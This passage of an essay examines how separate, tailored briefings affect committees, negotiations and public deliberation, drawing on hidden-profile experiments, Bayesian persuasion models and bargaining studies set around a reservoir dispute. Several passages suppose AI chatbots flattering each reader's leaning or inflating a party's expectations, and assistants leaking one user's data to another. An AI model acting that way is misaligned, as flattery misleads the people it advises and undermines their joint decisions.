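A vote counts members' opinions but not the reasons for them. If members talk before voting, they could pool their facts and reach a conclusion that none of them could have reached alone. Psychologists test whether groups do this using a task called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best choice only by combining facts that they hold separately.

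Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, ran the original experiment with 228 students. Groups of four chose between three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a 16-item profile. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, the other two had four of each, and the remaining items were neutral. In some groups every member read the full profiles, while in others each member read only part of them, but the four together held every item.

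One way of dividing the items was meant to create a false consensus. Each member read two of candidate A's eight strengths and all four of A's weaknesses, but all four of candidate B's strengths and only one of B's four weaknesses. So most members arrived at the discussion preferring B, and they could have corrected this in a few minutes by reading out their notes.

When everyone had read all the items, 83% of groups chose candidate A, compared with 18% when the items were divided among members. The discussions tended to preserve the distorted picture left by dividing the items, and groups mostly picked whichever candidate had the most support at the start.

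The same thing could happen with the reservoir. By the rough count used earlier, two of the agency's ten findings favour it and six count against it. Suppose six councillors, who all want the best for the town, each get a short briefing with both favourable findings and one of the six unfavourable ones, different for each councillor. If the findings matter about equally, all six councillors will start out in favour, because each has read two findings for the reservoir and only one against, even though the group as a whole has read all six against.

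Stasser and Titus explain the failure with a sampling model. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that many people know has more chances to come up. If each councillor who knows a finding has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a finding known to one councillor has a 30% chance of coming up, and a finding known to all six has an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶). The meeting would then hear about 1.8 points on each side on average, so a case with six points against the reservoir and two for it would sound evenly balanced. People also argue for what they already prefer. If that halves the chance that each councillor mentions their one finding against the reservoir, the meeting hears about twice as many points for it as against it.

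A later meta-analysis, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012), supports the general pattern. It combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone had than of those that only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Whether groups met in person or by computer made no difference. Groups that discussed more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

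Repeating shared facts seems to be mostly a waste of time. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what all three members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly if their members shared every relevant fact, because people judge new facts by the preference they came in with.

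None of these experiments used AI briefings, but a set of differently framed briefings resembles the information their participants received, with a core of shared facts and others that only one member holds. This harms the group's decision only if the shared and unshared facts support different conclusions. Stasser and Titus described distributions that should do no harm, such as one where each member's facts have roughly the same balance as the full set. Nobody has measured how often the facts shared across AI briefings give a misleading picture of the rest.

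The students also had no stake in the result and no master copy to open. And they were all on the same side. The farmers' union would hardly forget to mention the farm closures to the council, although it might choose its moment, as bargainers do. Hidden profiles are more of a danger within a party group, a cabinet or a committee, where people assume that their colleagues have read what they have. (Structured discussion, in which a chair asks each member for facts before opinions, is one possible cure.)

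### When opinions are enough

People in meetings often share their conclusions but not their evidence. Under strict conditions, sharing conclusions is enough to make them agree. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning the probability they gave something before seeing any evidence, and then see different evidence. He proved that if their new estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal.

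In one example, the council and the union both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the reservoir will work as forecast. Each then reads one engineering study, and both know that such studies are right 80% of the time. The council's study is favourable, so its estimate rises to 80%. The union's is unfavourable, so its estimate falls to 20%. They announce these estimates at the same moment, and each side can work out from the other's number whether the other's study was favourable. The two studies cancel out, so both estimates return to 50%, even though neither side has shown the other its study.

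The proof requires a common prior, estimates that are common knowledge, and people who update by the rules of probability. The example also requires them to be honest. When the parties are briefed separately, their estimates aren't common knowledge, but a meeting can fix that. A more lasting problem is what each side believes about the other's briefing. If the union thinks that a chatbot would have told the council "80%" whatever the study found, the union learns nothing from the council's number and stays at 20%. The council, which thinks its own briefing was fair, may make the same assumption about the union's briefing and stay at 80%. The two sides now know each other's estimates but still disagree, because they never had a common prior about how the briefings were written. If they agreed on how the system tailors its answers, they would discount those answers in the same way and Aumann's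 result would still apply.

A group can also agree without being accurate. Suppose the dam would be safe if two soil samples match and unsafe otherwise. Each sample is equally likely to be clay or sand, whatever the other is, and each party's briefing covers one of them. The council and the union both put the chance of safety at 50%, so they agree at once but learn nothing from each other's estimate. If they had shared their samples, they would have known whether the dam would be safe.

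### Knowing that the other side knows

Sometimes the parties believe the same fact and still can't act on it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, is the standard demonstration. In a version about a reservoir, the council and the union could jointly propose restoring the floodplain. There is a 70% chance that restoration wouldn't work, in which case neither should propose it. If it would work, each gains 10 from a joint proposal, but a party that proposes it alone loses 20.

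Only the council finds out whether the floodplain would work. If it would, the council's computer automatically emails the union's, and each computer then automatically confirms every email it receives. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, which would end the exchange. Each party can see how many emails its own computer has sent.

The reasoning starts from the least informed position:

1. A union that has received nothing should stay out. Most likely the floodplain wouldn't work and nobody wrote.
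2. Suppose the council has sent one email and heard nothing back. Either the email went missing (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, and then the union stays out. With no better than an even chance of company, the council can expect to lose about 5 by proposing (half of 10 minus half of 20), so it stays out too.
3. Suppose the union has confirmed once and heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, its confirmation probably went missing, which leaves the council in the position just described. So the union stays out.

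The same argument applies at every later step. After twenty emails, both know that the floodplain would work, each knows that the other knows this, and so on for many levels, but by this logic they still do nothing.

Real people would not reason through twenty confirmations, and Rubinstein called the result paradoxical, but the early steps are realistic. The union and the ministry were still at the first step, since each had read about the cheaper floodplain but did not know that the other had. A minister may reasonably decline to raise an option that nobody else seems to have heard of. An announcement to both at once removes the need for confirmations, which private messages can never complete.

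### A briefer who wants a particular result

Economists study what a party could gain by choosing who learns what, in a field called Bayesian persuasion. A sender decides in advance how the messages will depend on the truth, for instance by designing a research programme. The receivers know this rule, see their messages and update their beliefs correctly. A message is called a public signal if all receivers see it and a private signal if only one does.

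*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) describes a government that wants a committee of three to ban cars on certain days and needs two votes. All three members want the ban only if it would benefit society, and each votes for it if they think that is at least 50% likely. They initially think it is 30% likely, so without further information they reject the ban.

Suppose 30 of 100 such proposals are good and 70 are bad. If the government reports honestly, the committee approves the 30 good ones.

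With public signals, the government can do better by recommending all 30 good proposals and some of the bad ones. Members will follow a recommendation as long as at least half of the recommended proposals are good, so the government can slip in 30 bad ones. The committee approves 60 out of 100. In terms of probability, if the government recommends a bad proposal with probability r, a member who sees a recommendation believes the proposal is good with probability

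0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7r).

This is at least one half when r is at most 3/7. At r = 3/7, the total chance of approval is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

With private signals, the limit applies to each member separately. Each can receive a false recommendation on up to 30 bad proposals, which makes 90 false recommendations across the committee. With a public signal, the government gives all three members a false recommendation on each bad proposal it wants approved, although two votes are enough. With private signals, it can give the false recommendation to two members, picked at random for each of these proposals, and tell the third the truth. The 90 false recommendations are then enough to get 45 bad proposals approved. With the 30 good ones, the committee approves 75 out of 100.

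This gain comes from coordinating the private messages, so that false recommendations arrive in pairs and none are wasted. If the government instead sends members independent private messages with the same error rate, the committee approves about 58 proposals, fewer than with a public signal.

With no briefing, the members would reject every proposal and decide correctly in 70 cases out of 100. With the public signal, they are still correct in 70 cases, because they approve all 30 good proposals but also 30 bad ones. Under the private scheme, they are correct in only 55, which is worse than with no briefing. Yet each member's own belief is accurate, since exactly half of the proposals recommended to that member are good.

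A shared message is not always safe either. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) describes an election in which a candidate holds one of three equally likely positions, and each of three voters likes a different one. If the voters knew the position, two of them would vote against the candidate. But the sender can truthfully announce to everyone one position that the candidate does not hold. The two voters who like the remaining positions then each see an even chance that the candidate agrees with them, which is enough to win their votes, so the candidate always wins. The paper also shows that a computer can find the best scheme efficiently when messages are private, but in general cannot efficiently find even a rough approximation when they are public. The difficulty of the calculation would therefore not protect voters from private persuasion.

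### Voters who ask when their vote matters

The 75% figure assumes that each member votes according to their own signal, as if that vote alone decided the matter, and ignores what the others may have received.

A more calculating member who receives a recommendation would vote no, because that vote changes the outcome only when the proposal is bad. When the proposal is good, all three members receive a recommendation, so it passes however any one of them votes. When it is bad and two members receive one, each of those two votes is decisive. Economists call this the swing voter's curse. The scheme fails if every member reasons this way, because the group then rejects good proposals too.

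The government can respond by sending false recommendations to one more member than it needs, so that no single vote is decisive. With three members and two votes needed, that means sending them to everyone, and approval falls back to 60%. Larger committees give the government more room. For n members, k votes needed (fewer than all n) and a prior of λ, Kerman and colleagues derive a maximum of λ(n + k)/k if members take their signals at face value, and λ(n + k + 1)/(k + 1) if doing so must also be their best choice. With a prior of 30% the formulas give these approval rates:

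| Members | Votes needed | Public signal | Private, taken at face value | Private, with no decisive vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 80% | 67.5% |
| 9 | 5 | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| Very many | Just over half | 60% | 90% | 90% |

Heese and Lauermann go further, with strategic voters who also have some information of their own. In a large election, that information is normally enough to produce the right result, and it remains enough if a sender adds messages that are public, or private but independent. But if the private messages are correlated, the sender can bring about any outcome, including the exact opposite of what informed voters would choose.

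The manipulation works by making voters unsure how good everyone's information is. In nearly all cases, every voter gets a true message. In rare cases, almost everyone gets an uninformative message and a few get the opposite of the truth. Some voters consider only the cases in which their own vote would be decisive, which means the result is close. They reason that well-informed people would have produced a lopsided result, so a close one suggests that the rare, misleading set of messages was sent. They therefore conclude the opposite of what their own message says. Since the messages are nearly always true, the majority picks the wrong policy.

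This result shows what can happen in an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no voter would gain by being the only one to change. Heese and Lauermann prove that the same messages also allow an equilibrium in which the election comes out right, and the theory doesn't determine which one voters would settle into. Voters would also have to be unusual to read a true message as its opposite. But the scheme can work with few voters. In one of their examples, the sender gets its way 93% of the time with 11 voters. In another, with 199 voters, the scheme almost always works even though 40% of them take their messages at face value.

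The 75% example is probably more realistic, because Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, cite many experiments and election studies in which people took their information at face value when voting. They also find that, with such voters, a sender gains nothing by using private messages instead of a public one if, and only if, at least one voter has a veto. In one of their examples, a chief executive wants shareholders to approve a takeover that they think has a 33% chance of being profitable. When five shareholders split seven votes and the largest has three, private messages win approval 92% of the time. When one shareholder has four of the seven votes, and therefore a veto, the figure drops to 67%, the same as with a public message.

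The reservoir cannot go ahead without the ministry, which would pay most of the bill. Someone who wanted it built would have to persuade the ministry every time, and could not win by persuading the council and the union in turn.

### Comparing notes

The private scheme works only if members do not show each other their messages. In the car-ban example, all three receive a recommendation in favor whenever the proposal is good, so a single message against it proves it is bad.

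Suppose two of the three members compare messages and the third does not share hers. Both received the false recommendation on 15 of the 45 bad proposals that would have passed, and they still approve those. On the other 30, one of the two has the true message, so both now vote no and the proposal fails. The committee now approves 45 proposals out of 100 instead of 75, fewer than the government could have gotten approved with a public signal. If all three compare messages, the committee approves only the 30 good proposals.

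This assumes that the sender didn't expect them to talk. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies senders who do. In its example, a seller sends private advertisements to three buyers, one of them very sceptical. When the product is bad, the seller nearly always tells the sceptic so and tries to persuade the other two. If the sceptic makes that message public, the seller's payoff from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002. A seller who plans for a leak can send some discouraging messages at random even when the product is good, so that one such message no longer proves the product is bad. This keeps the payoff at about 0.22.

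Two AI briefings on the same question differ even when nobody has slanted them, so a councillor who finds a colleague's briefing gloomier will probably put it down to chance. A single comparison is therefore weak protection, and repeated comparisons work better. Haghtalab and colleagues show that, for some kinds of sender, the number of leaked messages needed to remove the sender's advantage from persuading receivers privately grows only with the logarithm of the number of receivers.

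Sharing only part of a briefing can fail to limit a manipulative sender. In *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) prove that when receivers each see several channels, some of them shared, the overlap restricts the sender only where one receiver sees everything that another sees. If the council and the union share three sources but each also has one of its own, a sender who controls all the sources can achieve as much as with fully private messages. The proof uses a method from cryptography that splits a message into pieces that mean nothing until a reader has all of them. Forwarding an extract of the union's briefing to the council may therefore not limit what a manipulator can do, though forwarding the whole briefing does.

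What people pass on also matters. In the model in *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang 2024), receivers forward a message only if it has persuaded them, as people tend to do with advertisements. The message against the car ban, which would expose the scheme, would therefore never be forwarded. Even so, unless the sender is risk-averse, sending messages through a network works no better than a public signal, except where sceptics have many more connections than believers. However, *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (2025) identifies cases in which adding links between receivers helps the sender.

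### A briefer with no aim of its own

The car-ban government coordinates three messages to reach a goal. A chatbot that fits each answer to its reader normally has no such goal and does not coordinate its answers. It responds to one reader at a time, and what it tells the council does not depend on what it has told the union.

In the extreme case, a flattering briefing only repeats the reader's own leaning. It contains no information, so the three committee members would reject every proposal, as they would have without a briefing, and be right 70 times out of 100. The briefing is wasted, but the result is better than the 55 they get right under private persuasion. They might also become more certain, as the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did. If readers lean in different directions, a flattering system pushes each one further that way, and some of the errors cancel in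 the vote.

Accommodation can still do some of the damage that a schemer would. Heese and Lauermann's result depends on people being uncertain about the quality of each other's information, and they point out that this uncertainty can arise without any sender. Council members already have it if they suspect that some of their colleagues' briefings are flattery. A system with no aim can also acquire one from its owner, or from whoever writes the documents it retrieves.

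The persuasion models also assume that receivers know the sender's rule, and this knowledge limits how far the sender can mislead them. Users of a chatbot rarely know how it tailors its answers. If the three committee members simply trusted every recommendation, the government could recommend all 100 proposals and win every vote.

Readers can't tell an aimed briefer from an accommodating one by looking at their own briefings, and neither can an auditor who checks one reader at a time. In the car-ban example, each member sees a recommendation in 60 cases out of 100, half of them good proposals, whether the government uses public, independent or coordinated messages. The approval rates still differ, at 60%, 58% and 75% respectively. A persona audit that reports only how often each persona hears a given fact would miss this difference. To detect it, the auditor would have to ask the same question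 as every persona, many times, and record which combinations of answers the personas receive.

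## What separate briefings do to a negotiation

Unlike a committee, which can outvote some of its members, a negotiation succeeds only if every party agrees. When the council and the union can't agree about the reservoir, the dispute ends in a court case, a strike or a minister's decision, which usually leaves both worse off. Giving both sides the same facts helps less than one might expect, because people who know which side they are on tend to interpret those facts differently.

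### One case file, two fair wages

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, asked 42 business students to negotiate a wage dispute at a small steel company. Half played the union and half the management, and both sides read the same five-page description. Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down what a neutral outsider would consider a fair wage. The estimates averaged $10.61 on the union side and $10.46 on the management side.

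Fifteen cents is not much, but the pairs who were further apart had longer strikes. The fitted equation was

strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × (union's fair wage − management's fair wage, in dollars),

so a gap of 50 cents went with about seven more days of strike than no gap. The gap explained about a quarter of the variation, which leaves a lot to other causes.

In a second experiment, 180 people negotiated teachers' salaries. Some pairs also read a page of background information, which a separate group had judged neutral. Of the pairs who read it, 22% settled on the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43% of the others. Thompson and Loewenstein warn that more information can "throw fuel on the fires of dispute". Their data only partly support this, since the extra page raised the teachers' idea of a fair salary but did not directly lengthen the strikes.

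### Learning your side before or after reading

These results don't show whether bias makes people bargain badly or stubborn people report biased views. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, distinguished between these explanations by changing when people learned their role.

Pairs of students read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Each knew that the other had the same file. A judge had also read it and set an award of $30,560, which the students did not know. They guessed the award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and named a fair settlement. They then had six rounds of five minutes to settle. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, each failed round cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000 each, and a pair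 that never settled got the judge's award. (The real stakes were lower, at one dollar for every $10,000.)

In one negotiation experiment, half the pairs learned who was plaintiff and who was defendant before they read the case file, and the other half learned only after reading it and making their guesses. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that people who knew their role from the start made more self-serving guesses, took longer to settle and settled less often. The impasse rates usually quoted are 28% for pairs who knew their roles before reading and 6% for the rest.

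That difference probably overstates the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Settlement was again rarer when participants knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful. A more cautious reading is that knowing one's role first plausibly makes settlement rarer, but by an unknown amount.

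### Why a gap in predictions blocks a deal

Suppose the plaintiff expects the judge to award P and the defendant expects D, and going to the end would cost each of them a further c in fees. The plaintiff gains from any settlement above P − c, and the defendant from any settlement below D + c. A settlement that suits both exists only if

P − D ≤ 2c.

In the accident game, 2c starts at $50,000 and shrinks by $10,000 with every failed round. In a later version of the experiment, the two predictions were $41,800 apart on average among pairs who failed to settle. That gap would leave room for a deal in the first round but not in the second, when settling saves only $40,000 in fees. Among pairs who settled, the average gap was $6,562, which would leave room through the fifth round. This arithmetic assumes that nobody's expectations change during the talks, though one purpose of talking is to change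 them.

### Listing the weaknesses in your own case

In that later version, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students, who all received the accident file and knew their roles. In about half the pairs, both students also read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to write down the weaknesses in theirs.

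| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Writing the list seems to matter more than being warned about the bias. In earlier work, the researchers told people about the bias without asking for a list, and neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

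The percentages represent nine failed pairs in one group and one in the other, and the students may have guessed what the exercise was for. Later studies also found weaker effects. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave a similar prompt to half of 468 law students acting as counsel in an injury case. The prompt reduced the bias in their predictions of the court's decision but not in their views of a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which the technique failed to reduce overconfidence. The researchers suspected that people with more at stake resist such prompts.

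The technique therefore looks better suited to disputes about what will happen than to disputes about what is fair. The council and the union have both kinds of dispute. A court ruling could show that they were wrong about the award for the farmland, but it would not settle whether 1,400 homes justify closing four farms.

### What a tailored briefing does before the reader starts

Researchers disagree about whether the bias arises from what people remember or from how they weigh it. Negotiators in Thompson and Loewenstein's study recalled an average of 4.2 facts for their own side and 3.5 for the other, but rated the two kinds of fact as equally important. Hippel and Hoeppner found instead that self-serving weighing of legal arguments accounted for the whole effect that knowing one's role had on settlement. Giving both sides a shared page of facts should help if people forget inconvenient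 facts, but it will help much less if they remember those facts and discount them.

Everyone in the accident experiment received all 27 pages, so they had to forget or discount the unwelcome facts unaided. A briefing written for a union can leave out facts that hurt its case, or put them last in softer words. The union's negotiators also know which side they are on before they read it. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the 1995 design is that people find it easier to read in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. If that is right, a negotiator should read the neutral report before the tailored briefing.

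Omissions from a briefing also undermine the 1997 remedy, in which negotiators list the weaknesses in their own case. A union negotiator can't list the 1,400 protected homes if her briefing left them out.

The effect of separate briefings may be limited. In the Swiss court summaries, the tilt in facts was small even when the prompt asked for advocacy. An AI system can also easily list the weaknesses in a party's own case. But the students in Babcock and colleagues' study wrote their own lists, and a reader may skim an AI-written one, much as people ignored the warning about bias.

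### Facts that only one side has

People in the accident experiment could disagree only about what the file meant. Separate briefings add another obstacle, because each side may know something the other does not. Landeo explains that economic theory predicts this difference in knowledge can cause impasse even between unbiased people.

Say that the four farms sue the ministry for an extra million euros for their land, and a trial would cost each side 100,000. The ministry's briefing includes a legal opinion that settles whether the farms' chance of winning is 20% or 80%. The farms have not seen it and consider both equally likely. They can make one demand:

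- If they demand 300,000, the ministry accepts whatever the opinion says, because a trial would cost it at least that much on average.
- If they demand 900,000, the ministry accepts only if their chance is 80%. Otherwise they go to court and end up with 100,000 on average. Since the two cases are equally likely, this demand is worth 500,000.

The farms sensibly demand 900,000, and half of such disputes go to trial. If both sides had read the opinion, they could have settled every dispute and saved the 200,000 in costs that each trial incurs. But the ministry may withhold the opinion deliberately.

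This may explain why research on information in bargaining seems to conflict. The Mercatus Center's *Using Neuroeconomics Experiments to Study Tort Reform* describes an experiment in which giving both parties more information about a case made settlement more likely, whereas Thompson and Loewenstein's extra page made people less likely to split the difference. The page listed grievances and concessions that each side could use as it liked, but it did not answer any question on which the salary depended. The legal opinion does answer a question on which the outcome depends, and a better estimate of the flood risk would too.

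### Finding the facts together

Joint fact-finding is a way for opponents to produce such answers without relying on each other's experts. Practice varies, but for the reservoir it would go roughly like this:

1. The council, the union and the ministry agree on the questions, such as how much floodwater the restored floodplain could hold.
2. They choose the experts together and agree who pays them.
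3. They settle the data, the method and the main assumptions before anyone has results.
4. The experts do the work, and all sides can question them about it.
5. One report sets out what the experts found and how uncertain it is, including points on which they disagree.
6. The parties negotiate, using the report but free to draw different conclusions from it.

In Step 3, as in the 1995 experiment, people commit to a way of judging before they know whom the answer will favour. Stark and Milyavsky note that negotiators often value an offer less simply because the other side made it. Negotiators may well treat the findings of the other side's hydrologist the same way, and using joint experts avoids this problem. However, the procedure is slow, and a party that gains from delay can argue about the choice of experts for months.

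The single negotiating text applies a similar idea to the agreement itself. A mediator asks the parties what they need and why, then writes a rough draft that nobody is committed to, whereas normally each side brings and defends its own. Both sides read the same draft and say what is wrong with it, without having to accept anything. The mediator revises it and repeats the process until further changes no longer help, then asks both sides to accept or reject it. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators took an Egyptian-Israeli text through about 23 drafts in 13 days.

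Both sides therefore always know what the other has read. The weakness is that whoever writes the first draft decides what goes into it, and people tend to amend a draft rather than replace it. An AI system could write 23 drafts in a few minutes, as systems that draft group statements for citizens already do, but most of those 13 days went to getting two governments to explain what they could not accept.

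### The seabed model

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973 and used single negotiating texts from 1975, produced the best-known example of a shared model that changed the course of a negotiation. Delegates had to decide what companies should pay to mine metal-rich nodules on the deep ocean floor. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted none. James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar who worked for the American delegation, documented what followed, and Roger Fisher and William Ury made it famous in *Getting to Yes*.

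Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of a seabed mine's costs and revenues, which could estimate how any proposed fee would affect the mine's profits. The model indicated that India's fee would make mining almost impossible, because companies would have to pay it about five years before earning anything. An investor who wants a 15% yearly return would need that $60 million to grow to about $121 million by then. The Indian delegate agreed to reconsider. The Americans, who had got most of their information from mining companies, learned that a mine could afford some initial fee, and they changed their position too.

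Unlike a briefing from one side, the model came from neither delegation, and either could use it to test any proposal. It also gave both delegations a respectable reason to change their minds when a concession might otherwise look like weakness. But it is hard to tell how much the model contributed, since the accounts come mostly from people who took part or who teach this style of negotiation. The delegates shared assumptions rather than established facts about an industry that did not yet exist, and the commercial mines they expected in the 1980s never opened.

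### Agreed facts without agreement

The same conference shows the limits of agreed facts. The delegates settled the financial terms, but the United States voted against the finished convention in 1982. The Reagan administration objected to other parts of the seabed regime, including compulsory technology transfers and how a new international authority would make decisions. No cost model could resolve a dispute over who should control the seabed. In 1994, governments revised the regime and dropped most of the detailed payment terms that the model had helped them negotiate.

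People can also agree on what happened and disagree about whether it matters. In Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, people completed a small task, and then a coin toss decided who got paid. In some pairs, a single toss paid one partner but not the other, while in other pairs each partner had a separate toss. The partners then earned money together in a quiz and bargained over how to divide it.

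Everyone knew how the tosses had gone. When one partner had won and the other had lost, the pair was less likely to settle if a single toss had decided both results than if separate tosses had, although the difference in money was the same. Losers thought the winner owed them something, while winners thought the past was irrelevant. Neutral judges mostly sided with the losers. The farmers might likewise agree with the ministry on every figure in the report and still refuse to sign because the previous reservoir also took their land.

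*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a real-world parallel in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides judged a fair salary partly by what comparable districts paid, but they disagreed in self-serving ways about which districts were comparable. The negotiators selected these facts themselves, without AI. The evidence also comes from a survey, and as Autor points out, some negotiators may have named the districts that suited their strategy instead of those they believed to be comparable.

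### AI advisers and mediators

The evidence on AI advisers in bargaining is mostly indirect, and the closest comparison is with human representatives. Spamann (2024) cautions that biases found in parties to a dispute may not carry over to their advocates, because the two roles may involve different psychology. Stark and Milyavsky found that law students were biased in the advocate's role too. They also describe a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, where 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants did worse at trial than they would have by accepting the other side's offer. The lawyers' years of experience made no difference. These figures cover only cases that reached trial, so they leave out everyone who judged well enough to settle.

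An AI adviser has no fee at stake and no reputation for toughness to protect, so its predictions could be more realistic than a lawyer's. Sycophancy could make them less realistic. In the accident game, if each side's chatbot encouraged its user to expect a result $10,000 better, the gap between their predictions would grow by $20,000. That would shrink the range of possible settlements by as much as two failed rounds would.

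In some experiments, AI systems do the bargaining themselves. In a 2025 competition run by MIT researchers, entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other in very large numbers. Warm negotiators did better overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. These results are useful to anyone who delegates a purchase, but because no people took part in the talks, they provide little evidence about whether people with AI advisers understand each other better.

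Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* and found that assistants are mostly organised around one person. The usual chat format has a single "user" role, and training typically rewards answers by one overall score that doesn't represent several people's different aims. A mediator, however, has to keep track of who wants what and who has agreed to what. An assistant that mixes up two speakers could attribute a union demand to the council, and Chen and colleagues list cases where an assistant mistakes another person's speech for its user's.

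The accident file would make a good test of AI advice. All pairs would read the full file and then receive one of three kinds of advice. In the first group, each side would have its own adviser that knew its role. In the second, both sides would read the same neutral analysis. In the third, each side would have its own adviser that began by asking for the weaknesses in its user's case. The researchers would then compare settlement rates and legal fees, and ask each side what it thought the other expected from the judge. To measure joint gains, they would need a dispute with several issues, because in a dispute over a single sum, one side's gain is the other's loss.

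### Private strategy and public facts

Negotiators may object that they have a right to confidential partisan advice, and they are right about much of what an adviser tells them. The union shouldn't have to reveal the lowest compensation it would accept, how long its members can hold out, or which demands it would trade away. If the council knew the lowest amount the union would accept, it would offer that amount. A list of weaknesses can also stay private, since its purpose is to correct the writer's expectations.

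The flood risk is a different kind of information, because it is the same whoever asks. A council that signs an agreement based on a wrong figure will have to live with the flooding, and a union that believes a wrong figure may turn down a good offer. Similarly, attorney-client privilege in American law protects what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts.

Some information is hard to classify as either shared fact or private advice. If the union pays for its own soil survey, the results are facts about the world, but requiring the union to share every result could discourage it from commissioning a survey. A forecast of what a court would award mixes facts with a party's assessment of its own case. The parties can agree in advance on rules for such material, for example that anyone who relies on a survey in the talks must disclose all of it.

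An AI system could write one factual document for all parties and a separate strategy memo for each. Everyone would receive the facts in the same words, although a memo could still encourage its reader to dismiss them. The memos would also need separate accounts, because Chen and colleagues warn that shared assistants can expose one user's stored data to another. A mediator that revealed a union's minimum acceptable terms to the employer would do more damage than a slanted briefing.

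## What public deliberation needs its participants to share

Theorists of deliberative democracy think a collective decision is legitimate when people reach it by giving each other reasons. On this view, citizens settling a public question owe each other reasons that negotiators can keep private, since a deal only requires both sides to accept it. How much damage separate briefings do depends on what people must have in common to reason together this way, and the theorists disagree about that.

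### Reasons that others can challenge

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the most influential account of what deliberation requires in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). According to the summary in *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo et al., 2026), people judge an argument by whether it is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether it is right by norms that others can accept. A listener can challenge the speaker on any of these, and the speaker must then give reasons.

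Suppose a farmer tells a town meeting that it would be wrong to close four farms to keep some basements dry. Listeners can ask whether four farms would really close, whether she is defending a way of life or the price of her land, and why the farms should count for more than 1,400 homes. They need to hear her claim and be able to check it, but they don't need to have read what she has read.

Private briefings make it harder to challenge how an issue is described. If the council's briefing describes the compensation for farmers as generous, that word may influence the vote, but the people who know that the law doesn't cover lost income never see the briefing and can't object.

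Habermas also thought that people can argue about one point only if they take many others for granted. He called this shared background the lifeworld. If the council and the union disputed the river's course, the agency's honesty and the meaning of "flood" at once, neither could offer anything the other would accept as a reason. The theory therefore requires some common ground, but it doesn't specify how much or require everyone to get it from the same document.

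### Common experiences

In *Republic.com* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that democracy needs two things that perfect filtering would remove: exposure to material people would not have chosen, and a range of experiences that most of them have in common. General-interest newspapers and broadcasters provided both as a by-product. Someone who bought the paper for the football also saw the headline about the flood, as did neighbours who read the same paper.

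The loss of a shared text is a separate worry from filter bubbles, which have changed opinions less than many people feared. A thousand citizens could each read a balanced briefing and still have no text in common. An AI system could easily meet Sunstein's first requirement, that people encounter material they didn't choose, by adding a finding the reader didn't ask about. But it can't meet his second, that citizens have experiences in common, by tailoring each briefing to its reader.

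### Whose baseline it is

Other theorists replied that a supposedly neutral common ground usually reflects somebody's point of view. Iris Marion Young argued in the 1990s that calm, general, impersonal argument favours people whose education taught them to talk that way. Nancy Fraser pointed out that excluded groups have often needed separate places to work out their own views before confronting the wider public. One of her examples is the term "sexual harassment", which feminists had to invent. Before they did, an honest official report on working conditions could have omitted the subject without anyone on its advisory board noticing.

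Hausladen and colleagues give a current example from urban planning, where researchers use "moto-normativity" for the habit of treating streets designed around cars as normal. A leaflet that gives the arguments for and against bike lanes can still present parking as the default and everything else as a change that needs defending.

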